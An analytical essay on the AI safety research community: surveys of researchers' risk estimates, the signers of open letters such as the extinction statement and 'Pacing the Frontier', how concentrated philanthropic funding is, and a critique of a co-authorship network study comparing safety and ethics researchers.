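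Forecasting panels can help show whether experts exaggerate the speed of AI progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2030 from AI experts, 2037 from members of the public, and 2028 from superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events of all kinds. The superforecasters have no career in AI to promote, so their earlier date makes it harder to dismiss the experts' forecasts as enthusiasm for their own field. However, a person can expect rapid progress and still think it will be safe.

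Many experts expect AI to turn out well. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. This is consistent with AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which 68% of respondents thought that machines better than people at every task were more likely to have good effects than bad ones. Nearly half of those respondents still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

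The most recent poll, by Cybernews, is also the weakest. It questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. According to Playtech.ro, 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% thought it not at all plausible. But more respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run (48.5%) than expected it to be bad (29.1%).

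With 103 respondents, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of almost ten percentage points either way. "Somewhat plausible" could mean anything from a remote possibility to an even chance. The poll took place a month after Coxon's resignation, when the danger was constantly in the news. It is one of the few sources of evidence on what researchers have thought since the summer of 2026. Its results don't suggest that the concern has faded, but they can't show that it has grown.

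### Concern without agreement on the pace of AI

Most researchers now want more research on AI safety. In the 2016 AI Impacts round, 47% wanted society to give it more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey by a different team, found that 68% did, and in the 2024 AI Impacts round the figure was 72%. The 2021 survey defined AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Someone who only wanted chatbots to make fewer mistakes could agree, so the 72% does not measure how many researchers fear a catastrophe.

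AI researchers disagree on whether to slow down AI development. In 2024 AI Impacts asked respondents which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Of those surveyed, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 29% chose the current pace, and 34% chose a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024.

These figures show that many concerned researchers do not want a slowdown. Of all respondents, 51% gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and 34% preferred a slower pace of AI development. Even if everyone who preferred a slower pace was also in the concerned group, a third of that group preferred the current pace or a faster one. The true share is probably higher, since some people who want a slower pace are worried about jobs or misinformation instead.

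The Cybernews poll seems to show more support for restraint than in 2024. Nearly 40% of its respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and Sandle reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. The difference may reflect a real change after the incidents of 2026, but it may equally come from the smaller sample or the narrower question. A researcher can want the largest companies to slow down while hoping that everyone else in AI will speed up.

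## Who voices the concern in public

Most concerned researchers have probably never voiced their concern under their own names. The public hears the concern mainly through open letters and through interviews with a few well-known scientists and executives.

### Five open letters

The Future of Life Institute organised three of the five best-known letters, including the one from 2015 that supported research on robust and beneficial AI. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* took signatures only from employees of AI companies.

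| Letter | What it asked for | Signatures | How organisers checked them | AI researchers among the signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Thousands | Unclear | Many, but no count |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model | 31,810 | Email check, spam filters, staff review; some false names at first | No count; over 1,500 professors of all subjects in the first nine days |
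| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Hundreds | Email confirmation or personal contact | More than 100 AI professors at launch |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | 134,015 | Email check, spam filters, staff review | No count |
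| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | American support for international tools to slow AI development | 1,134 at launch, later 1,386 | Unclear; 267 anonymous at launch | No count; all work at AI companies |

The totals for the two later Future of Life Institute letters mostly measure the reach of a public campaign. The superintelligence statement had just over 2,000 signatures when The Daily Beast reported on it and almost 65,000 by the time of a Future of Life Institute newsletter. The newsletter's list of prominent signers included eight Nobel laureates, the singer Kate Bush and the political strategist Steve Bannon. People could also sign through the campaigning site Eko, and plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, suspected that those signatures were counted with less checking.

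The pause letter's total is uncertain for a different reason. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) lists 31,810 signatures, but two students who studied the letter reported more than 50,000 within two months. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute admitted that the text had spread on social media before its planned release and that some people had maliciously added others' names. It now says that it runs several checks on every signature it publishes, which may explain the lower total.

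Scientists are easiest to identify on the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which labels almost every signer either an "AI Scientist" or an "Other Notable Figure". Of the first 50 signers, 29 are labeled AI scientists. The best-known people are at the top, so the share may differ further down. The labels are also rough, since a director of "marketing science" at Meta counts as an AI scientist. The Center published only names that met its standard of prominence, so the list's length does not show how many people were willing to sign.

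Job titles are less helpful for identifying the researchers who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the full list of signers on launch day. Several chief scientists come first, and further down are a recruiter, a labour economist and someone who sells to the public sector. Many others are "Member of Technical Staff", a title that Anthropic and OpenAI give to both researchers and engineers. Anthropic had 533 signers and OpenAI 330, together about three-quarters of the list.

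### What a signature shows

Signing a letter shows that someone was willing to be associated with its text, but how much can be inferred about their view of catastrophic risk depends on the wording. The 2015 letter called only for more research of a kind that few people would oppose. LeCun signed it and later became the best-known critic of the idea that AI threatens humanity, so a count of concerned researchers should not include every 2015 signer.

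The extinction statement is the best evidence of concern because its one sentence is about extinction, and it would be odd to sign it while thinking the chance negligible. But a signer might put the risk at 1% or 50%, and might want any policy or none. That vagueness helped the organisers get signatures, since every extra sentence would have given someone a reason to refuse.

Company leaders have been more willing to sign statements that required little of them. Cheddar reported that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected the pause letter, which proposed a halt that would have stopped their largest projects. Two months later, executives from all three companies signed the extinction statement, which proposed no specific remedy. The 2025 statement called for a prohibition, and the AI executives the institute highlighted as signatories were Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, neither of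 whom ran one of the largest developers.

Even a short text can mean different things to its signers. The 2025 statement calls for "a prohibition", and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described it as a ban. Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, because it only required developers to show that the technology was safe first.

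Another problem with *Pacing the Frontier* is that the companies it concerns supported it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also said that the world might at some point need to pace AI, in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed. Employees who signed were agreeing with their bosses, which is safe and may even help their careers.

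The request was also conditional. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the letter as asking the American government to support "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fortune (2026) explains that such tools would make it possible to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. People could sign because they feared extinction or cyberattacks, or because they wanted to be sure a rival would slow down too.

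The 267 anonymous signers are the least likely to have been seeking their employer's approval, since their employer would not know they had signed. But outsiders can't check who they are.

### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, contacted early signers of the pause letter to learn what they had in mind. They did this for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailing the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly all the early signers from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions (26%) and spoke to 21 of the signers. The sample includes professors, company heads and retired academics from five continents, but the authors acknowledge that it is small and biased. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

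Almost none of the people they heard from expected a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed did. Many did not agree with the text either. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read all of it. They signed because they thought AI development was moving too fast and they wanted someone to pay attention:

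- **Developers.** Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious when their rivals were not.
- **Regulators.** Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would.
- **The public.** James Koppel, a software researcher who feared extinction, would do a lot to persuade even one person to take the risk more seriously.

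Their worries also varied, and included misinformation, fraud with cloned voices, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, weapons and the environmental cost of large models. Struckman and Kupiec write that only "a few" shared the letter's focus on existential risk, without giving an exact number, and that many were far more concerned with present problems. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us", and would not say whether it was coming.

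The other signers may still have thought extinction possible. The questionnaire asked whether AI with the wrong goals was a greater concern than malicious use, but not how likely extinction was. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, talked in an interview about propaganda, careless engineering, and machines that pursue a badly chosen objective. Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT, told his interviewer he was most worried about weapons. Both signed the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety published a few weeks after their interviews.

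The same gap appears between the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues and those by AI Impacts. The interviews are good evidence that the pause letter's signers were not all preoccupied with extinction, but a poor basis for estimating how many of them were concerned researchers.

### The same names at the top

Some people signed more than one of these letters. Bengio and Russell advised on the pause letter and signed it, then signed the statements on extinction and superintelligence. Hinton signed both statements. Musk signed the 2015 letter and the pause letter. Some celebrities also signed more than once, including the musician Grimes, who signed the extinction and superintelligence statements.

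A comparison of the extinction statement with *Pacing the Frontier* shows how misleading the top of a list can be. At least seven of the first twelve names on *Pacing the Frontier* had also signed the extinction statement:

- John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, both co-founders of OpenAI
- Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, all co-founders of Anthropic
- Anca Dragan of Google
- Dawn Song of Meta.

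At least 15 of the 867 named signers (less than 2%) had signed both, though the true overlap is probably somewhat larger. Nearly all the names were new, but a reader who saw only the first dozen would think the same people were signing again.

The signers differ partly because the Center for AI Safety wanted prominent people for its 2023 statement, and many who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would have been too junior then. The new names show that more people are now willing to voice the concern, but most of them work for two companies and may have persuaded one another rather than coming to it independently.

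News reports often focus on a few prominent people. International Business Times Australia chose five to represent the warnings of September 2026: Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky, Coxon and Hubinger. Axios listed four people, including Hinton and Hubinger, so the two reports named seven people between them. Two articles can't establish a pattern, and a proper measure would count quotations across thousands of articles. The nearest equivalent is a 2018 analysis of British news about AI of every kind, in which researchers at the Reuters Institute in Oxford found that about 12% of the articles mentioned Musk. That is a very large share for one man who does no AI research, though the study counted mentions rather than quotations, and many of the articles had nothing to do with catastrophe.

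The well-known people who voice concern also agree less than grouping them together suggests. International Business Times Australia reports that Bengio wants limits on releasing models that could escape human control, while Yudkowsky wants to halt the training of superhuman systems altogether. Coxon suggested agreements to slow down. Hinton mainly urges caution and has said anybody who puts a probability on extinction is "just making a wild guess".

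### Why a concerned researcher may say nothing

Speaking out can cost an employee money. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by interfering with any "vested economic benefit", which would include company shares. Some of them feared retaliation. The Hill reported that six of the 13 signed anonymously, and quoted the signatories' complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

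Nearly half of the 2024 letter's thirteen signers hid their names, compared with 24% of the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* at its launch in 2026. Thirteen people are too few for a firm comparison, but a difference is to be expected because the 2024 letter criticised employers, while the 2026 letter had their support. It is more surprising that almost a quarter still chose anonymity in 2026. They may have worried about future employers, online abuse, or seeming to speak for their company.

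University researchers have more to fear from looking foolish than from confidentiality agreements. The Center for AI Safety introduced its statement by saying that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told reporters that the organisers had to get people "to sort of come out of the closet", because many had been discussing the danger only among themselves. He wanted the statement to succeed, so he had a reason to suggest that many more people privately agreed with it. But both sides describe some embarrassment, and the laughter that Gebru recalled gives a young academic good reason to keep quiet.

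Researchers may also be wrong about what their colleagues think, which social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Suppose that 40 people in a department of 100 are concerned, and each would speak up if they thought at least 30 colleagues agreed. If they all guess that only ten do, nobody speaks, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that the guess was right. A visitor would conclude that hardly anyone there is concerned. A published list showing each of them that at least 30 colleagues agreed could end the silence quickly. The Center for AI Safety had this in mind when it said that its statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried.

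The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022 shows that AI researchers misjudge one another's views. A few months before the release of ChatGPT, 480 people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, gave their opinions on various claims and guessed how many of their colleagues would agree. They guessed that almost half of the field believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did.

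In the same survey, 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That was a substantial minority, and few of them had said so publicly at the time. But "plausibly" is a weak word, and the respondents were volunteers who made up only a small part of the field. The large error about scaling concerned methods, so it does not show whether researchers underestimated or overestimated their colleagues' fear of catastrophe.

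Later evidence on this point is anecdotal. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". His remark and Coxon's claim about executives' private fears both suggest that outsiders underestimate the concern at Anthropic, but neither man measured what employees believe about one another's views. A survey could easily measure this by repeating the AI Impacts question on extinction and asking each respondent to guess the median answer.

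Researchers who don't sign public letters about AI risk can't be assumed to be either secretly worried or sceptical. People who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to organise a letter about it, and many researchers dislike signing things. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,054 signers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at launch. The four companies in Olson's count, which also included xAI, had more than 11,000 employees, so perhaps nine in ten did not sign. The two groups don't match exactly, and some employees may never have seen the letter.

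### The sceptics' public voice

Public scepticism may depend on even fewer people. International Business Times Australia featured five worried experts but named only one critic, LeCun. When the extinction statement appeared, DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that LeCun was the only one of the three "godfathers of AI" who had not signed. Ng and Etzioni are the other sceptics who are often named. Journalists quote these critics, like Hinton and Bengio, because they are distinguished scientists, but that doesn't show how many colleagues share their views.

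Sceptics have written letters too. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published one that called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity, and more than 1,300 people signed it. As with the other letters, a signature shows only that the signer was willing to endorse the text. Signers may still have thought a catastrophe possible, since respondents to the AI Impacts surveys often expressed both hope and fear. It is also unclear how many signers did AI research, because the organisers drew on the whole computing profession.

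A July 2026 letter supporting open-weights models, which anyone can download and modify, is even weaker evidence of scepticism, because people can support open models and still want a way to slow the most advanced ones. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign the letter, but The Next Web points out that some of the companies whose employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* had championed openness only days before.

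Refusing to sign a statement is also a poor guide to what researchers believe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. Three years later, Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and 61 other people from the company signed *Pacing the Frontier*, with Zhao among the first signatories listed. Some of them may have held the same views in 2023, when the company's most famous scientist told the press that such fears were baseless.

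Sceptics can also have reasons to keep quiet. If Marks is right about Anthropic, a junior employee there who thinks the danger is exaggerated disagrees with most of the people who decide on promotions. *Pacing the Frontier* let worried employees sign anonymously, but it gave colleagues who disagreed no anonymous way to say so.

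## How concentrated the funding and the collaboration are

Most of the charitable money for work on AI risk comes from one funder. In 2025 Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until that November) gave about $409 million to AI safety and related work. The other funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $157 million combined. Manifund, which runs a website for charitable grants, is on its own list, and many of its figures are best guesses from public information.

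| Funder | Who is behind it | 2025 (millions of dollars) | Expected in 2026 (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | A non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Large donors whom it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit founded in 2019 | 30 | 100 |
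| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funds | Various | 7 | 33 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

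Coefficient's share of the 2025 total is 72%, or 67% without the 85 million dollars from a fund that also covers other global catastrophes. The other figures are also imperfect. For example, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that only 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to AI. But no plausible correction of this kind would bring Coefficient's share below 60%.

In 2025, the field's charitable funding was slightly more concentrated than if two donors had each given half. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total, which gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. For 2025, that number is 1.8. Staff are far less concentrated, since the largest employer on McAleese's lists has only about 7% of them.

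The expected figures for 2026 lower Coefficient's share to 54% and raise the number of equal-sized funders to 3.0. However, the billion dollars counted for Coefficient covers all catastrophic risks, including engineered pandemics. Its published grants for 2026 and the large ones it has announced separately add up to about 527 million dollars. If it gave nothing more to AI this year, its share would be 38%. The forecasts for other funders are also unstable. In August the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast that Longview would give 350 million dollars in 2026, and by November the estimate was 200 million.

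The number of funds also overstates the number of donors. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, almost as much as Tallinn, who used to finance the fund alone. Coefficient Giving depends less on Moskovitz and Tuna than it did. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the money it directed from other donors more than doubled in 2025, although this covers all its causes.

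### Governments and companies

Manifund's table leaves out most government money and everything that AI companies spend on their own safety teams. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset published on an internet forum in July 2026, lists five large sources of government money: $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million from Canada, $20 million from the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million from Australia. Together they make up about 40% of the $764 million in grants that the dataset itemises.

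The dataset's author is probably wrong to conclude that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The dataset records about 335 million dollars from all sources from 2024 to June 2026, less than Coefficient alone gave in 2025. Many charitable grants are missing, whereas a government programme is easy to find and appears as one large sum. The five government sources average about 90 million dollars a year over three and a half years.

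Company spending is harder to estimate because the companies don't publish it. An estimate can start from the two counts of safety staff at the four large companies, 105 (McAleese) and 373 (Glass.ai). This estimate assumes each person costs 1 million dollars a year in pay, computing and overheads. That figure is invented, and the last row of the next table uses 2 million instead.

| What the 2025 total includes | Total (millions of dollars) | Coefficient's share |
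|---|---|---|
| Charitable funders only | 566 | 72% |
| Also governments | 656 | 62% |
| Also 105 company staff at 1 million dollars each | 761 | 54% |
| Also 373 company staff at 1 million dollars each | 1,029 | 40% |
| Also 373 company staff at 2 million dollars each | 1,402 | 29% |

So Coefficient may pay for anywhere from under a third to over half of all the work. In the last row, the four companies together spend more than it does, but their money goes mostly to their own employees. Researchers who work at a non-profit or want to start a new organisation cannot draw on that money in the same way, so the 72% is more accurate for them.

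Some of the new money creates a different dependence, on an AI company. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs its programme on AI risks. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than 130 million dollars in grants under that programme, but had not published a list of recipients by November. Astralis, by contrast, takes no money from the large AI companies or their employees. In September 2026 Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed 50 million euros over three to seven years through a foundation in Berlin.

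Long-established foundations have given much less. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists one of the few examples, two grants worth $450,000 for meetings between scientists from different countries. These grants hardly change anyone's share of the total, but they show that at least one large donor from outside the original network now thinks the subject deserves some money.

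### What a dominant funder can decide

A funder with most of the money can influence which questions people are paid to work on. Coefficient usually finds grants through its own research rather than open applications, so its staff largely decide what to look for. In September 2025 it recommended $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research. According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, the grant was for a larger research team, an internship and fellowship programme, and a governance team.

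In July 2026 Coefficient announced a grant of 160 million dollars to Resolution, a research organisation, which was more than all the other funders in the table together gave in 2025. *Regranting in 2026* claims some of the credit for Manifund, because four people Manifund had entrusted with grant money gave 143,000 dollars in 2023 to start Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution. If that account is right, small donors can affect which groups survive long enough for the largest donor to notice them.

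Coefficient also helps to train newcomers. A physicist who wants to move into AI safety can take a course from BlueDot Impact, which received 25.6 million dollars from Coefficient in 2025, and then apply to BlueDot for up to 200,000 dollars to support her while she changes career. Coefficient ran a similar funding programme itself until September 2026, when it handed the programme over to BlueDot with a grant to support it. If she starts an organisation, BlueDot may give her a first grant and introduce her to Coefficient for a larger one. BlueDot has other donors and makes its own decisions, but if she doubts that advanced AI is dangerous, her doubt may count against her at several of these stages.

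Grant-making panels also overlap. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's organisers invited nine outside organisations to comment on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The four whose names are public are the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Coefficient has funded at least two of them. The panel's opinions are not binding, and the organisers say their earlier messages wrongly described it as able to approve or veto grants. The head of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on Schmidt Sciences' advisory board, and the head of the new Transformative AI Fund is one of Lightcone Commons' fifteen evaluators. An applicant whom one fund rejects may therefore deal with some of the same people at another.

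Funders can also affect what people say in public. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation for a grant to one researcher because it objected to his public statements. Any donor may reasonably do this, but it matters more in a field with few donors because the researcher has fewer other funders to turn to.

This shows that Coefficient could steer the field, but it is harder to tell how much it has. *A genealogy of AI safety* compares grants with papers and finds that the two rarely rise together. The number of papers on interpretability, by a rough keyword search, rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, yet the dataset contains only about 1 million dollars in grants specifically for that subject. Companies and general-purpose grants must have paid for much of the work, so this figure understates the total funding. Still, the subject grew nearly twentyfold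 without a large donor dedicated to it. Grants for AI governance grew before the number of publications did, from 0.4 million dollars in 2018 to 18.4 million in 2023, so funders probably had more influence there.

### Whether the belief or the money came first

Defenders of the funders reply that the funders paid for work on a danger others had ignored, and that somebody had to be the first large donor. The order of events supports this for the founders of the field, who took up the problem years before Open Philanthropy's grants, so the grants were not their reason for starting. Bostrom's institute opened in 2005, and the dataset shows almost no money before 2014. Open Philanthropy gave 1.2 million dollars to technical safety in 2015, 6.6 million in 2016 and 43.2 million in 2017, including a single grant of 30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit.

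Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has also invited other philanthropists to support the field, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). A donor who wanted to keep control would have little reason to publish such an appeal. But Coefficient advises wealthy people on where to give, so some of the new money may follow its recommendations. It has tried to limit one conflict of interest. When it invests in AI companies for charitable reasons, it normally gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it does not profit from companies affected by the policy work it funds.

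The order of events is weaker evidence about people who joined later. Someone who entered the field in 2024 through a paid fellowship may have been worried for years or may have picked up the concern during the fellowship. To find out, researchers would need to survey applicants, including those who were turned down, about the risk before any funding was awarded and again later.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

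In November 2022 the field lost one of its largest donors, the FTX Future Fund. The fund was a charity linked to the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire and a prominent effective altruist. Between February and August 2022 it gave $18.7 million to named recipients in AI safety, and an estimated $32 million in all. When the exchange went bankrupt, the grants stopped and some recipients had to give money back.

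The field does not seem to have depended heavily on FTX's money, since more organisations have opened than closed. *A genealogy of AI safety* records 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year, and 31 openings between 2024 and mid-2026 against 8 closures or changes of purpose. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted, received 6.6 million dollars from FTX in July 2022, 38% of what it got that year from FTX and Open Philanthropy together. Open Philanthropy gave it another 5.3 million in 2023, and in 2026 Coefficient announced a grant of more than 70 million over two years.

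The test was mild because the largest funder was still there to help. The estimated 32 million dollars from FTX was about 13% of the 242 million in grants that the dataset lists for 2022 and 2023. Some of the 242 million came from governments, so FTX's share of the charitable money was higher. The remaining funders could have replaced FTX's money by giving about 15% more. If Coefficient had withdrawn in 2025, the other funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did to replace its funding. Governments and companies might have hired some of the people affected, but many non-profits would probably have closed.

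ChatGPT came out in the same month that FTX collapsed and brought AI a great deal of public attention and new money, so the field's growth after 2022 doesn't show what the loss of FTX would have done without ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have checked whether the people who lost their grants stopped worrying about AI. The field survived the loss of a large donor, but this is only weak evidence about why the concern persists.

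### A study of the field's culture

The researcher Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues looked for that explanation in the field's habits as well as its money. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024, they asked how people in AI safety form and maintain an "epistemic community", meaning one with its own values and ways of deciding what is true. An announcement by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, names four people from the centre as collaborators on Ahmed's research into AI safety.

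They looked closely at the field's forums, career advice, forecasts, prizes and research, but did not run a survey or count anything. They concluded that several overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, had merged into one community. In their account, recruiting people and producing knowledge support each other. Their example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums and takes a job at an AI company because of what she has read. In her spare time, she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. By then the community's ideas are also reaching journalists and officials, partly because other members have taken jobs in universities and policy organisations.

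This is a believable description of the way many specialists entered the field, and it explains how a shared view could last longer than the donor who helped spread it. Ahmed and her colleagues wrote that the community was "still going strong" after FTX's bankruptcy. They thought the grants had strengthened it, but by 2024 it no longer needed that donor.

The study examined places where the community gathers, so it was bound to find people who share ideas. It would have missed a researcher who reached the same conclusion in an ordinary university department and never read the forums, so it can't show what proportion of concerned researchers belong to the community. It also deliberately left out parallel groups, such as researchers in AI ethics. Most specialised fields have their own meetings, career advice and prizes, so without a comparison we can't tell whether AI safety is unusually closed.

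Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue in which the study appeared, were more worried about the power of industry. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes their argument that a "small cohort of industrialists" limits what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. If they are right, a larger share of company money would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna but no more independent overall.

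### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller made the kind of comparison that Ahmed's study lacked. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model then judged to be about AI safety or AI ethics. They classified a paper as safety if all its keywords came from the safety list (such as "reward hacking"), as ethics if they all came from the ethics list (such as "algorithmic bias"), and as mixed if it had keywords from both. They classified authors the same way, by the keywords in all their papers. To study collaboration, they linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper, which gave a network of 4,564 authors.

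Their best-known result is that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp, which they call homophily, the tendency of people to work with others like themselves. They describe these as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on safety or on ethics, but that can't be right under their own definitions. If an author has used only safety keywords, each of that author's coauthors has at least one safety paper and so can't be exclusively an ethics author. There could therefore be no links between the two exclusive groups.

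The other published percentages suggest what happened. For safety authors 73.5% of links stayed within safety, and for ethics authors 68.2% stayed within ethics. If there were 100 links between the camps, these rates would imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics:

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

The sum works only if every author belongs to one camp or the other. But 2,328 of the 4,564 regular authors, or 51%, were mixed, meaning they had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller therefore probably assigned each mixed author to the nearer camp. If so, the 83.1% figure does not show this overlap.

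Even so, the figure is well above chance. With two camps of these sizes, about half of all links would stay within a camp if people chose their co-authors at random. But the method itself causes part of the difference, because two co-authors get their labels partly from the paper they wrote together. Their labels will therefore tend to match whatever their wider interests are. For someone with only two papers, the joint paper may decide the label.

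Roytburg and Miller's second main finding is about the people who connect safety and ethics researchers. If a safety researcher has written a paper with Maria, and Maria has written one with an ethics researcher, the shortest path between those two researchers runs through Maria. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller took this as evidence that the exchange between the two groups depends on a few central people.

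They compared the real network with two kinds of artificial ones to see how much of this would arise by chance. In the "shuffled" version, everyone keeps the same co-authors, but the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random. In the "rewired" version, everyone keeps the same number of co-authors, but the links are random. The table shows the share of paths that ran through the top authors, before and after the best-connected people were removed.

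| Authors removed | Top 1%, real | Top 1%, shuffled | Top 1%, rewired | Top 5%, real | Top 5%, shuffled | Top 5%, rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Random labels give 52.9%, so the division between safety and ethics accounts for only about five percentage points of the 58.0%, a statistically significant but small difference. The rewired network gives 38.3%, so about two-thirds of the concentration would exist simply because some people have many more co-authors than others. Any field with a few very prolific authors would show something similar. The abstract's claim that 5% of the papers carry more than 85% of the connections appears to come from the same results, which are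 about authors rather than papers. In those results, the real figure is 88.1% and the shuffled one is 86.4%.

Roytburg and Miller also say that the connections between the camps are extremely fragile, because the top-1% figure drops to zero once the 100 best-connected authors are removed. It also drops to zero in both artificial networks, as expected, since removing those 100 removes all 46 people in the top 1%, who can then no longer be on any path. Roytburg and Miller add that connectivity falls much faster in the real network than in the artificial ones, but after 200 removals their top-5% share had fallen least in the real network, by 37 points, compared with 39 in the shuffled network and 59 in the rewired one.

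Another measure suggests a modest divide. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs with one author from each camp were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were that close, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety author than of another ethics author. Within seven steps, the gap between the camps was no longer significant.

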